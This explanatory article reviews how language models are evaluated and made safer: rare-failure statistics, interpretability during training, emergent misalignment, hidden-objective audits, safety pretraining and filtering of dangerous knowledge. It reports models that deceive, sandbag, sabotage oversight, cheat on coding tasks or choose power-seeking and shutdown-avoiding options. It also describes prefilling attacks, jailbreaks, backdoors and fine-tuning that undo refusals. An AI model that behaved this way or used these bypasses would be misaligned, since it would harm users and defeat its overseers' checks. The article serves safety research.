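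Anthropic then changed the model. Quartz reports that the snapshot predated the mitigations Anthropic added to the final version. The model's main fault seems to have been following its system prompt too readily, even when the instructions were harmful. Anthropic's system card has a section on this excessive compliance and also covers deception, sandbagging and sabotage. The card's results are for the final model unless otherwise specified.

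Apollo doesn't appear to have repeated its own tests on that model. A comment quoted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it strange that Anthropic hired Apollo, received such a strong warning and then didn't hire it again for the final evaluation. The writer still thought Anthropic had done better than companies that neither admit such risks nor take reasonable steps against them.

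*Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more technical reason for a second test. It argues that an obvious fault can hide less obvious ones. If a model obeys harmful instructions too readily, testers may blame that for behaviour that has a different cause. Once the developer has fixed the obvious fault, a second outside test could be almost as valuable as the first.

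Apollo's result may have been a wrong forecast of the finished model, because Anthropic changed the model after seeing the result. The test was still useful because it found a serious problem while Anthropic had time to retrain the model. The public has to rely mostly on Anthropic's own tests to judge whether the repair worked.

### Tests on versions other than the released one

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups much less time than before to test its models, and that it often tested earlier checkpoints instead of the versions it released. Critics, including a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, said a company should evaluate the model it releases. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were practically identical to the released models, and that automation had made its testing faster.

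OpenAI's answer is reasonable if the last changes were small, and a developer can check this by running some of the same tests on both versions. Suppose each version attempts 1,000 separately chosen tasks and passes about half. Chance alone could produce a difference of 4 points, so the developer could detect a large change in ability but not a small one. Giving both versions the same tasks would make the comparison more precise.

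A small change in training can still have a large effect on behaviour. For example, one of OpenAI's updates to GPT‑4o made the model sycophantic, which tests of the previous version would not have revealed. Early testing leaves time for slow work such as expert red-teaming, but developers need to repeat at least the tests that later changes are most likely to affect.

### What a clean result leaves open

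Even a test of the exact version that people will use can miss rare failures. If a model passes 1,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, because a model with that rate would still have about a 5% chance (0.997^1000) of passing every trial. At a 0.3% failure rate, ten million uses would produce about 30,000 failures.

If a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the model's failure rate, with 95% confidence. The real rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. To be 95% confident that the model fails less than once in ten million uses, a developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure. The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test.

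Each trial in this calculation has only two outcomes, failure or no failure. But language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that the model refuses once might succeed on the thousandth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learn more from the same requests by estimating the chance that each one produces the harmful behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. They then use the highest probabilities to estimate how much higher the maximum would be in a larger set of requests.

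As an invented example, suppose that the worst request in a typical set of 100 succeeds once in a million attempts, or 10⁻⁶, and the worst in a typical set of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. With ten times as many requests, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, as the method assumes, the worst of 10,000 requests would succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in their sample.

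The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual safeguards wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for this kind of misuse came within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% did. Some forecasts were much further off, and the average error over that range was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to wrongly conclude that a model is safe to release.

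Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers generated complete answers and checked them for a key piece of information. They predicted whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts, and were right 75% of the time.

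The method also estimates the total risk from many unlikely failures. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one does is 63%, even though no single request would look worrying.

Jones and colleagues tried the same approach on misaligned actions. They wrote multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's weights elsewhere, then varied the system prompt to see which instructions made the model choose it. They forecast the highest probability of the model choosing that option under any prompt, and were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small sample had made the bad option more likely than not. The researchers caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not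 match what it does in open-ended work.

Estimating tiny probabilities by generating thousands of answers takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a technique from statistical physics that reaches a rare event through a series of more likely intermediate steps. Its estimates could be used as the starting figures for a forecast like the one by Jones and colleagues.

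The forecasts have limits. The researchers never tested a forecast for a set more than 1,000 times larger than the sample, and going from 1,000 trials to ten million uses is a 10,000-fold increase. They also drew the small and large sets from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail, and customers find uses that no tester imagined. A small public trial would supply more realistic requests, though it couldn't show how people will use the model a year later. The probabilities apply only to the version that the researchers measured, so a developer that trains the model further has to measure them again.

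## What interpretability shows during training and after it

A behavioural test can only measure what a model already does. Interpretability researchers hope to detect a new skill or habit earlier, while the mechanism behind it is still developing. Barez and colleagues define a progress measure as a number calculated from a model's internals that changes continuously as a mechanism forms. It can therefore track the mechanism before the behaviour changes. A developer with a good progress measure for writing malware could follow it across checkpoints and respond while the model still failed every malware test.

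### Grokking

The best-understood progress measures come from a very small network that learned to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on addition modulo 113, in which the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. For instance, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible addition problems for training and the rest for testing.

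The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on unseen ones, so it had evidently memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Anyone who tracked only the accuracy on unseen sums would have seen little change for thousands of passes, then a sudden jump.

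To find out what had changed, Nanda and colleagues took the finished network apart. It treats each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by rotating through both angles, so a total above 112 comes round to the beginning automatically. It does this at five different speeds, or frequencies, and then scores each possible answer c to the sum a + b. Leaving out the different weights that the network gives the frequencies, the score is:

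**score(c) = sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113) for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52**

The five cosines are each 1 for the right answer, giving a score of 5, but they add up to about −2 for an answer that is off by one. The right answer therefore has a clearly higher score, even on sums that were not in the network's training data.

Once they knew the method, the researchers could measure how much of it the network had built at earlier checkpoints. For the restricted loss, they deleted everything from the network's output except the five frequencies and measured how well it still predicted. This loss falls as the network learns to add. For the excluded loss, they deleted only the five frequencies and tested the network on its training sums. This deletion barely affects a network that has memorised the answers, but it makes one that adds by rotation do badly.

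| Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen sums | What the network is doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High | Memorising answers |
| 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high | Building the rotation method |
| 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly | Discarding the memorised answers |

The network developed a working method for computing sums, based on rotations, over about 8,000 passes through the training data, while its loss on unseen sums stayed flat. Its performance on those sums improved suddenly when it lost the memorised answers. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, caused this change because the rotation method needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do.

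Nanda and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The analysis took a lot of manual work, and the two measures apply only to small networks doing this one task. The researchers also couldn't use them to predict when the jump would come. Language-model pretraining differs in the amount of data, the weight decay and how often the model sees each example, and Barez and colleagues say nobody has shown that the numerical results of grokking studies carry over to it. Another reason for caution is that when Nanda's team gave its networks enough data, the delay disappeared, and performance on training and unseen sums improved together.

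### Induction heads

The benefit language models get from longer text, called in-context learning, rises suddenly early in pretraining. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) looked inside models for the cause in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, which removes much of the effect of the model's general ability. The result is negative because later tokens are easier to predict, but researchers usually drop the minus sign.

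Before the change, the benefit was less than 0.15 nats, the unit for losses calculated with natural logarithms. Afterwards it was about 0.4 nats. This means that a model typically gave the right token about 1.2 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50 before the change, and 1.5 times as much after it. In the larger models, the change happened only 1% or 2% of the way through training.

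Components called induction heads formed at the same time. An attention head is a part of the model that selects which earlier tokens to use, and an induction head is an attention head that works with another one in an earlier layer. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and reaches "Mrs" again, the earlier head has already added to each token some information about the one before it, so the model has stored with "Dursley" that it followed "Mrs". The induction head uses that information to make "Dursley" more likely to come next.

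Olsson and colleagues checked this on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. After the change, the models were better at completing the Dursleys' name when it came up again. They were also worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and a model that copies earlier patterns would expect it again.

To test whether the heads cause the improvement, the researchers altered some models so that a single layer could do the work of both heads. One-layer models normally gain little from extra context, but the altered ones did benefit from it, and altered deeper models improved earlier in training than usual. In small models built only from attention heads, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker. The researchers had only 15 checkpoints for them and did not remove any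 of their heads, so some other development, such as learning to combine layers, might have produced both the heads and the improvement.

Induction heads are more useful for explaining the jump than for predicting it, because they appear at the same time as the behaviour. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found the same timing in a small, controlled experiment. However, Barez and colleagues report that in such experiments many heads develop gradually and their combined effect produces the sharp change, so measuring individual heads might give some warning.

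Two studies give better examples of internal changes that precede improvements in performance. Barez and colleagues describe a study of models trained to fill in missing words, in which attention patterns that follow grammar appeared before scores on a grammar test improved. Suppressing the patterns delayed the improvement. In another study, circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge had plateaued, before its performance rose quickly.

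It may also become possible to calculate when a mechanism will form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the input length, so an input twice as long means about four times the wait. They derived this for a minimal task and a modified model, so it can't yet be used to predict the timing of events in a commercial training run.

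### Following features across checkpoints

Monitoring a training run requires finding the same internal feature at each checkpoint, which is difficult because training can change how the model represents it. A simple probe measures a model's activity along one direction. If further training rotates the relevant direction by 60 degrees, the probe picks up only half of the signal, and at 90 degrees it picks up none. The loss of a probe's signal could therefore mean that the model has lost a bad habit or only that it now represents the habit differently.

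Barez and colleagues confirm that probes trained on one checkpoint get worse when researchers apply them to another. Features continue to drift after their meaning has settled, although they eventually stabilise. One component of a model may also take over an algorithm from another, and induction heads can turn into a different type of head that later does most of the learning from examples. A developer can refit its probe at every checkpoint, but this requires labelled examples each time, which may be scarce for a rare fault.

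Sparse autoencoders are also hard to compare across checkpoints. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. If they train a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint, they get separate dictionaries with no record of which features correspond.

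Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, avoided this by using crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. For each piece of text, a crosscoder calculates a single list of feature values, f, and uses it to reconstruct the activity of every checkpoint:

**reconstruction for checkpoint c = W(c) · f + b(c)**

W(c) contains each feature's direction vector at checkpoint c, and b(c) is a constant adjustment. A feature can point in different directions at different checkpoints and still be the same dictionary entry. If a feature doesn't exist yet at an early checkpoint, its vector there will have a length close to zero.

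The researchers trained crosscoders on public checkpoints of three models, each with about a billion weights. One of them, Pythia, was close to guessing on tests of whether a verb agrees with its subject after 128 million tokens of training, and scored above 90% by 4 billion. To find the features responsible, the researchers estimated how much the model's preference for the right verb would shrink if they switched off each feature at each checkpoint. They then calculated how much of a feature's total effect belonged to each one:

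| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The singular noun "woman" | 55% | 10% | 34% |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

A researcher can use these percentages to see when a feature mattered most, but not how much it mattered, because the shares add up to 100% even for a feature with a tiny effect. Across the models, more abstract features generally replaced features for particular words and word fragments.

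Internal changes can be hard to interpret. In a second model, OLMo, accuracy mostly levelled off after about 33 billion tokens, but internal activity kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion. A developer that treated every such change as a warning would have to investigate many that had no visible effect on the tested skill.

Bayazit and colleagues also chose their checkpoints in hindsight, after seeing where accuracy and activity had shifted, and always included the last one. A developer could train a crosscoder on the checkpoints it has so far, but would probably need to train another to include later ones.

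Some researchers avoid choosing a feature in advance by estimating the local learning coefficient, which describes how much a model's weights can vary without raising its loss much. Lower values indicate a simpler solution. Barez and colleagues report that the estimates change when known structures form, and that a version for single attention heads revealed a circuit nobody had described. That version takes a lot of compute, and researchers have used it only on toy models. So far, researchers have matched changes in the coefficient to known events only after training, and have not used it to predict an event before it happened.

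### Early signs of misalignment

One safety problem that can arise during training is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad examples of one narrow kind starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning GPT‑4o on sets of 6,000 examples. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

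The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. When they changed these features artificially, ten stood out because raising them made ordinary GPT‑4o misbehave and lowering them made the misaligned versions behave better.

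The strongest of the ten, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", is most active on pretraining text in which morally questionable characters speak. Increasing its activation made GPT‑4o answer like a comic villain. The researchers think fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character learned in pretraining that would give such advice. Because this character also has other bad habits, the model's behaviour gets worse in general.

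The result that matters most for early checks comes from mixing good and bad examples in different proportions. Each mixture produced a separate fine-tuned model:

| Fine-tuning data | Share of bad examples at which the toxic persona rose | Share at which misaligned answers appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code with security flaws | 5% | 75% |
| Subtly wrong health advice | 5% | 25% |

With 5% bad data, the models scored 0% on the misalignment test, although the feature was already more active. Barez and colleagues cite this work when they say that internal features sometimes detected misalignment before behavioural tests did, where "before" means at a lower share of bad data. The researchers compared separately trained models, so the result doesn't show that the feature would rise at an earlier checkpoint of a single run. Developers could still use the feature to screen data, for example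 by fine-tuning a copy of the model on a sample and checking the feature's activity before using the full set.

Another model in the study had learned to cheat on coding tasks. It too scored 0% on the 44 questions, but its toxic persona was more active than normal. In broader tests, it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The internal check therefore detected a problem that the main behavioural test had missed, though other behavioural tests could also detect it.

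Wang and colleagues found that this feature perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones. This result overstates how well the feature would work elsewhere, because they found it by studying several of the same models. They also explain that theirs was an easy case because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, could trigger it readily and had a grader that could detect it. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so its effects were likely to be among the most obvious changes in the model.

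The researchers made the task somewhat harder by repeating the first step without the 44 questions, using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona and three sarcasm-related features still ranked in the top 100. A person or another model could read through 100 features and notice these, but the researchers don't know how well the next step would work without a known misbehaviour to measure.

A developer would also have to decide how large a rise should count as an alarm. A very low threshold might lead it to reject a model that never misbehaves in use, while a high one would remove the advantage over ordinary tests. The study gives no false-alarm rate for realistic training, which usually changes many things about a model at once.

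### Prediction and hindsight

Barez and colleagues point out that almost all of this evidence is retrospective. Researchers usually study a mechanism in the finished model, derive a measure from it and apply it to checkpoints saved during training. Nanda's team could choose the five frequencies only because it had already analysed the trained network. Someone training a new model doesn't have the finished version to study, and may not know which mechanism to look for.

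Earlier models help to some extent. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers repeat a training run, internal representations generally develop at similar stages, as abilities do. A developer would still have to find the relevant feature again in its new model, and a change in the data or design could alter the timing.

Persona vectors come closer to predicting how training will change a model. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activity that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy or malice. Researchers can extract it automatically from a plain-language description of the trait, so they don't need a model that already misbehaves. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which movement along these directions during fine-tuning correlated strongly with changes in personality. The researchers could also use the vectors before fine-tuning to flag datasets, and even single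 examples, likely to produce an unwanted trait.

A 2026 study found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment score afterwards. The effects of fine-tuning may be easier to predict than those of pretraining because the model already has most of its features, and fine-tuning often only strengthens or weakens them. Persona vectors require the developer to name the trait it is worried about, so they are better suited to sycophancy than to a fault nobody has thought of.

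Barez and colleagues suggest treating such a measure much like a forecast of test scores when a training run is in progress, with an acceptable range and a response to any breach set in advance. After responding, the developer would test whether the problem was gone and whether it came back with further training. No one has published a system that does all of this at scale.

To test an early-warning measure fairly, researchers would write down before the run which internal reading should come before which behaviour, and by roughly how many tokens. Afterwards they would count the correct warnings, the misses and the false alarms. Until such trials exist, developers have good reason to run more behavioural tests on a checkpoint when an internal measure raises an alarm, but not to run fewer when the reading is normal. The readings may also stop being useful if developers train a model against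 the probes that produce them.

### Models built to be readable

A developer can decide before training what some of a model's features will mean, instead of searching for features afterward. The company Guide Labs did this for Steerling‑8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

The team first built a system called Atlas to produce a list of concepts. Atlas extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. It then labelled over a trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and academic writing, so that the model could learn the concepts along with the text.

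A concept module sits between the model's main network and the final step that scores possible words. Each word's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from labelled concepts and from a remainder that the labels don't cover. Suppose the word "loan" scores 4, with 2.5 from the concept of banking, 0.5 from law and 1 from the remainder. Switching off banking lowers the score to 1.5. The team can therefore correct some behaviour by turning a concept up or down, without retraining.

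Steerling‑8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden words. Because it has learned to handle missing words, its developers can more easily measure how much a word in the prompt influenced the answer. They can also trace an output to similar training data.

Guide Labs treated readability as something to measure alongside the loss. It used four measures:

- how accurately the model predicts which concepts are present
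- how cleanly it separates the labelled concepts from everything else
- how much of each prediction passes through the concepts
- how well the model's version of a concept matches its label.

All four measures improved as the team increased computing power over a thousandfold range. The team also used smaller models to forecast Steerling‑8B's results, and three of the four forecasts were close. With such measures, a developer could notice early that a training run is producing a less readable model than planned.

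To measure how making a model readable affects its efficiency, the team trained models with and without the concept module. The module made them slightly less efficient, but the difference stayed about the same as the models grew. It makes up 4% of the weights in Steerling‑8B. The team trained the finished model on 1.2 trillion tokens in pretraining and 150 billion in mid-training. It scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

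The comparison with other companies' models is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the drawbacks of the module itself, because those models differed in computing power and in other ways. The experiment with and without the module is better evidence. Neither figure includes the work of labelling a trillion tokens, which an ordinary developer wouldn't have to do.

A readable final step also leaves much unexplained. The sum shows that banking made "loan" more likely, but not how the main network identified banking as the topic. A habit that Atlas has no concept for, such as a new form of deception, could pass through the unlabelled remainder. A developer might see the remainder growing without knowing what was in it.

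However, built-in concepts should make it easier to compare checkpoints, because training keeps tying each concept to the same label. It is still unclear whether the approach will work for the most capable models. Madsen and colleagues expect the module to account for less than 1% of the weights in models that large, but this is an extrapolation. Even the largest K2-Horizon model has nearly 50 times as many weights as Steerling‑8B.

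Training forces most of a weight-sparse transformer's weights to zero, so each part connects to only a few others and researchers have fewer connections to trace. Unlike Steerling's concepts, the parts have no labels, so researchers still have to work out what each one does. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether models designed for interpretability will ever allow a complete understanding. Developers also have to commit to such a design before pretraining, when they know least about which parts of the model they will need to understand.

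### Auditing finished models

A finished model is easier to study in one respect, because its features no longer change. Auditors can also compare it with the version from before post-training, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT‑4o. The researchers expect this method to need changes for a real product, since long post-training may alter a model's features too much for an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and they suggest crosscoders for such cases.

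An audit is hardest when nobody knows what fault to look for. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and had several teams try to discover it, as practice for finding a hidden goal that a future model might acquire by itself. Barez and colleagues explain that the teams used different techniques, which made it possible to compare how well each one worked.

Because the organisers planted the objective, they can tell whether an audit has succeeded. With an ordinary model, auditors who find nothing can't tell whether they missed something. But success on a planted objective may not carry over to a natural one, because a goal that developed gradually over months of training on many tasks might leave fainter or more scattered traces.

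Anthropic has also used interpretability on models it was about to release. It suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's representations of being tested to check whether the model would still behave well without them, which ordinary testing can't easily establish. Such experiments provide stronger evidence than a probe alone because, as Madsen and colleagues note, a probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it.

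Barez and colleagues warn that changing one feature may also affect others, or may produce the expected behaviour in a way the researchers didn't intend. If a model behaves worse after auditors suppress its recognition of tests, the auditors need to check that the cause isn't damage to something else. Wang and colleagues guarded against such damage by limiting each change so that no more than 10% of the model's answers became incoherent.

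Auditors can also ask the model about itself. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which models trained to disclose hidden objectives did so with high accuracy. Without such training, a model may invent a plausible explanation or give contradictory answers to differently worded versions of the same question. A model with a goal to hide might also lie. Auditors can test some explanations. For example, if a model claims that a particular fact decided its answer, they can change its internal representation of that fact and see whether the answer changes.

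A model's statement that it has no hidden goal is much harder to check. Some researchers conclude that safety will eventually require a complete account of how a model works, because a partial one can always miss something. Others prefer to develop tools for particular problems now, even if those tools leave most of the model unexplained. Barez and colleagues report that even researchers who want a complete account think current tools are far from providing one, and that detailed analysis of the largest models is expensive and sometimes impractical.

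## Whether faults are harder to remove after pretraining

If post-training could reliably remove any fault a model had picked up in pretraining, a developer would lose little by waiting to test the finished model and correcting its faults then. Supporters of safety pretraining think that later training mostly hides these faults. If they are right, a developer has to catch a fault in the data or the base model, or pay to repeat pretraining.

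### How a fault can survive safety training

Safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, according to research by Qi and colleagues that Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, review. The model learns to begin with "I'm sorry" when a request looks harmful, but what it would write after "Sure, here is" changes much less. The risk therefore has two parts:

**chance of a harmful answer = chance of a willing opening × chance that a willing opening leads to harm**

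Suppose safety training cuts the chance that a model starts its reply to a harmful request willingly to 1%, but leaves a 90% chance that it gives a harmful answer once it has started that way (both figures are invented). The model then gives a harmful answer 0.9% of the time, so it looks safe in a test. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the willing opening and has the model continue from it, so the model gives a harmful answer 90% of the time.

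Harmless training can have a similar effect. A company might fine-tune the model on thousands of questions that it should always answer. This could make the model more likely to start its reply willingly, whatever the request. If the chance of a willing start rose to 40%, the model would answer 36% of harmful requests.

By 2024, Qi and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to undo a model's refusals, and that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions could weaken them. Hubinger and colleagues had planted backdoors, which are bad behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger, and found that they survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against attacks. Ji and colleagues later offered a theoretical explanation, that further fine-tuning tends to pull a model back towards its pretraining data, which is far larger than the data used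 to align it.

These results show that refusals can be fragile and that some faults can last, but not that faults from pretraining are especially hard to remove. Hubinger's team planted its backdoors on purpose, so its experiment can't show how often an ordinary fault would survive. A better test would compare models that had different pretraining but the same training afterwards.

### The same safety training on different base models

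Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Safety Pretraining*, using models with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5, then had another model rewrite the moderately harmful passages with more context. For example, a web page of lynching postcards became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about the history of racism. They turned the most harmful text into moral lessons and into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why. They also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages.

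Before any post-training, the ordinary base model continued 44% of harmful prompts and the one pretrained with all these changes continued 11%. All the models then went through the same instruction training, which included examples of refusals, and afterwards they refused nearly every harmful request. A developer that tested only after this training would have thought them equally safe.

The difference came back after one more round of training, on school mathematics problems. The ordinary model now complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. The researchers repeated the test on models with different pretraining data:

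| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |
| All of these, with warning tags | About 8% |

The model pretrained only on the safest text did worse than the ordinary one. Maini and colleagues think it had seen too little harmful text to learn how to respond to it. Simply deleting such text could therefore make this fault worse.

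The last row depends partly on SafeBeam, a text generation method that uses the tags. SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations of an answer and checks how likely the model is to produce the warning tag after each one. It drops the half where the tag is most likely and continues with the most probable of the rest. When the researchers introduced the tags only in fine-tuning, the model answered about 30% of harmful requests after the mathematics training, nearly four times as many as when it had learned the tags in pretraining.

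### When to introduce safety data

Several of the same researchers then varied when the safety data entered pretraining (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*). They again trained models with 1.7 billion weights, on 600 billion tokens each. They introduced the rewritten passages, refusals and tags at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model trained only on text rated safe.

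They tested two ways of generating answers. In ordinary decoding, the program picks at random from the model's ten most likely next tokens, giving more weight to the likelier ones. The other method was SafeBeam. The best starting point depended on which one they used:

| Test | Safest start with ordinary decoding | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
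| After further training on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Jailbreaks optimised against each model | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary decoding, the base model trained without the safety data was the least safe, which agrees with the earlier result for safe-only text. The jailbreaks in the last row are strings of characters that a program adjusts over 500 steps to make the model begin its answer with "Sure".

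Introducing safety data early did not make the models noticeably less helpful. With ordinary decoding, these models were slightly more willing to answer harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused somewhat more harmless requests but answered the rest more helpfully. A probe also separated safe text from harmful text most accurately when training included the tagged data from the beginning.

The first version of the paper, in January 2026, concluded that introducing the data earlier generally produces more robust models. Most of the SafeBeam results fit that conclusion. With ordinary decoding, introducing the data 20% or even 60% of the way through pretraining was often better than including it from the start, though never introducing it was worst for the base model.

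Sam and colleagues acknowledge that models that start earlier also see more safety data. A model that starts at 0% has all 600 billion tokens in which to encounter it, while one that starts at 60% has only the last 240 billion. The advantage of an early start under SafeBeam might therefore come from seeing more tagged examples rather than from seeing them sooner. The amount of data doesn't explain the results for ordinary decoding as easily, because models with less safety data often did better there.

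The experiment also provides less evidence about faults that are hard to remove than its title might suggest. The models with a late start had trained on safe text rather than ordinary web text until then, so they had little harmful behaviour to unlearn. To test whether faults become harder to correct over time, researchers would need to train models on unfiltered text first, then introduce the same amount of safety data at different points. Without such a test, developers have no good estimate of when in pretraining it becomes too late to act.

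### A little toxic data can help

The poor results for safe-only text have a possible explanation in the way models store concepts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, start from the fact that a model has to represent more concepts than its activity has dimensions. Some concepts therefore have overlapping directions. For each one, the researchers define entanglement as its largest overlap with any other:

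**entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j**

Each v is a direction with a length of 1, so the overlap is between 0 and 1. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with some harmless concept, then moving the model's activity one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along that concept's direction, so correcting the fault damages something useful. In a very small network, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it to the training data.

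They then trained models with about a billion weights on cleaned web text and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% toxic data. It gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts about 13 demographic groups:

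| Correction | Clean data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic to begin with, but every correction worked better on it. Under strong steering, jailbreak attacks succeeded against it 38.5% of the time, compared with 46% for the model trained on clean data.

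Strong steering made the toxic-data model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23. Comparing the two models at similar losses is fairer, and the toxic-data model was still much less toxic. Under medium steering, it had a toxicity score of 8.2 and a loss of 2.85, while the clean model under strong steering had a toxicity score of 19.8 and a loss of 2.88. With more than 10% toxic data, toxicity under steering began to rise again, though it stayed below the clean model's.

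This is the most direct evidence against the claim that faults absorbed in pretraining resist later repair, because more exposure to toxic text made toxicity easier to correct. However, Li, Chen and colleagues tested their models against jailbreaks but not after further fine-tuning, which is when the models of Maini and colleagues failed. The toxicity corrections might wear off in the same way. The models Li, Chen and colleagues tested were also small and had trained on fewer than 26 billion tokens, so the best share of toxic data for a commercial model could be very different, or zero.

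### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering has worked much better for specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter second stage. A less strict version used a classifier in the second stage to keep flagged documents that it classified as harmless. The filtering needed less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

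The filtered models scored much lower on questions about the subjects the researchers used as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. They did no better than chance when they had to assess each possible answer without the others. Their general abilities showed no measurable loss.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still had less of it than the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards added in post-training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of the better ones, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

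Filtering makes the knowledge harder, but not impossible, to restore. The attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training and took around 17 hours on two chips. The researchers concede that this isn't much, and that someone able to run a short attack could probably run a longer one. They expect good data to be the bigger obstacle. The test questions and scientific texts they used, which cover biology and other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to make.

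An attacker may not need to retrain the model. The filtered models could answer questions about a paper well when its abstract was in the prompt, and an agent with a search tool could find the same information online. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, so it works well alongside filtering. However, none of the safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage.

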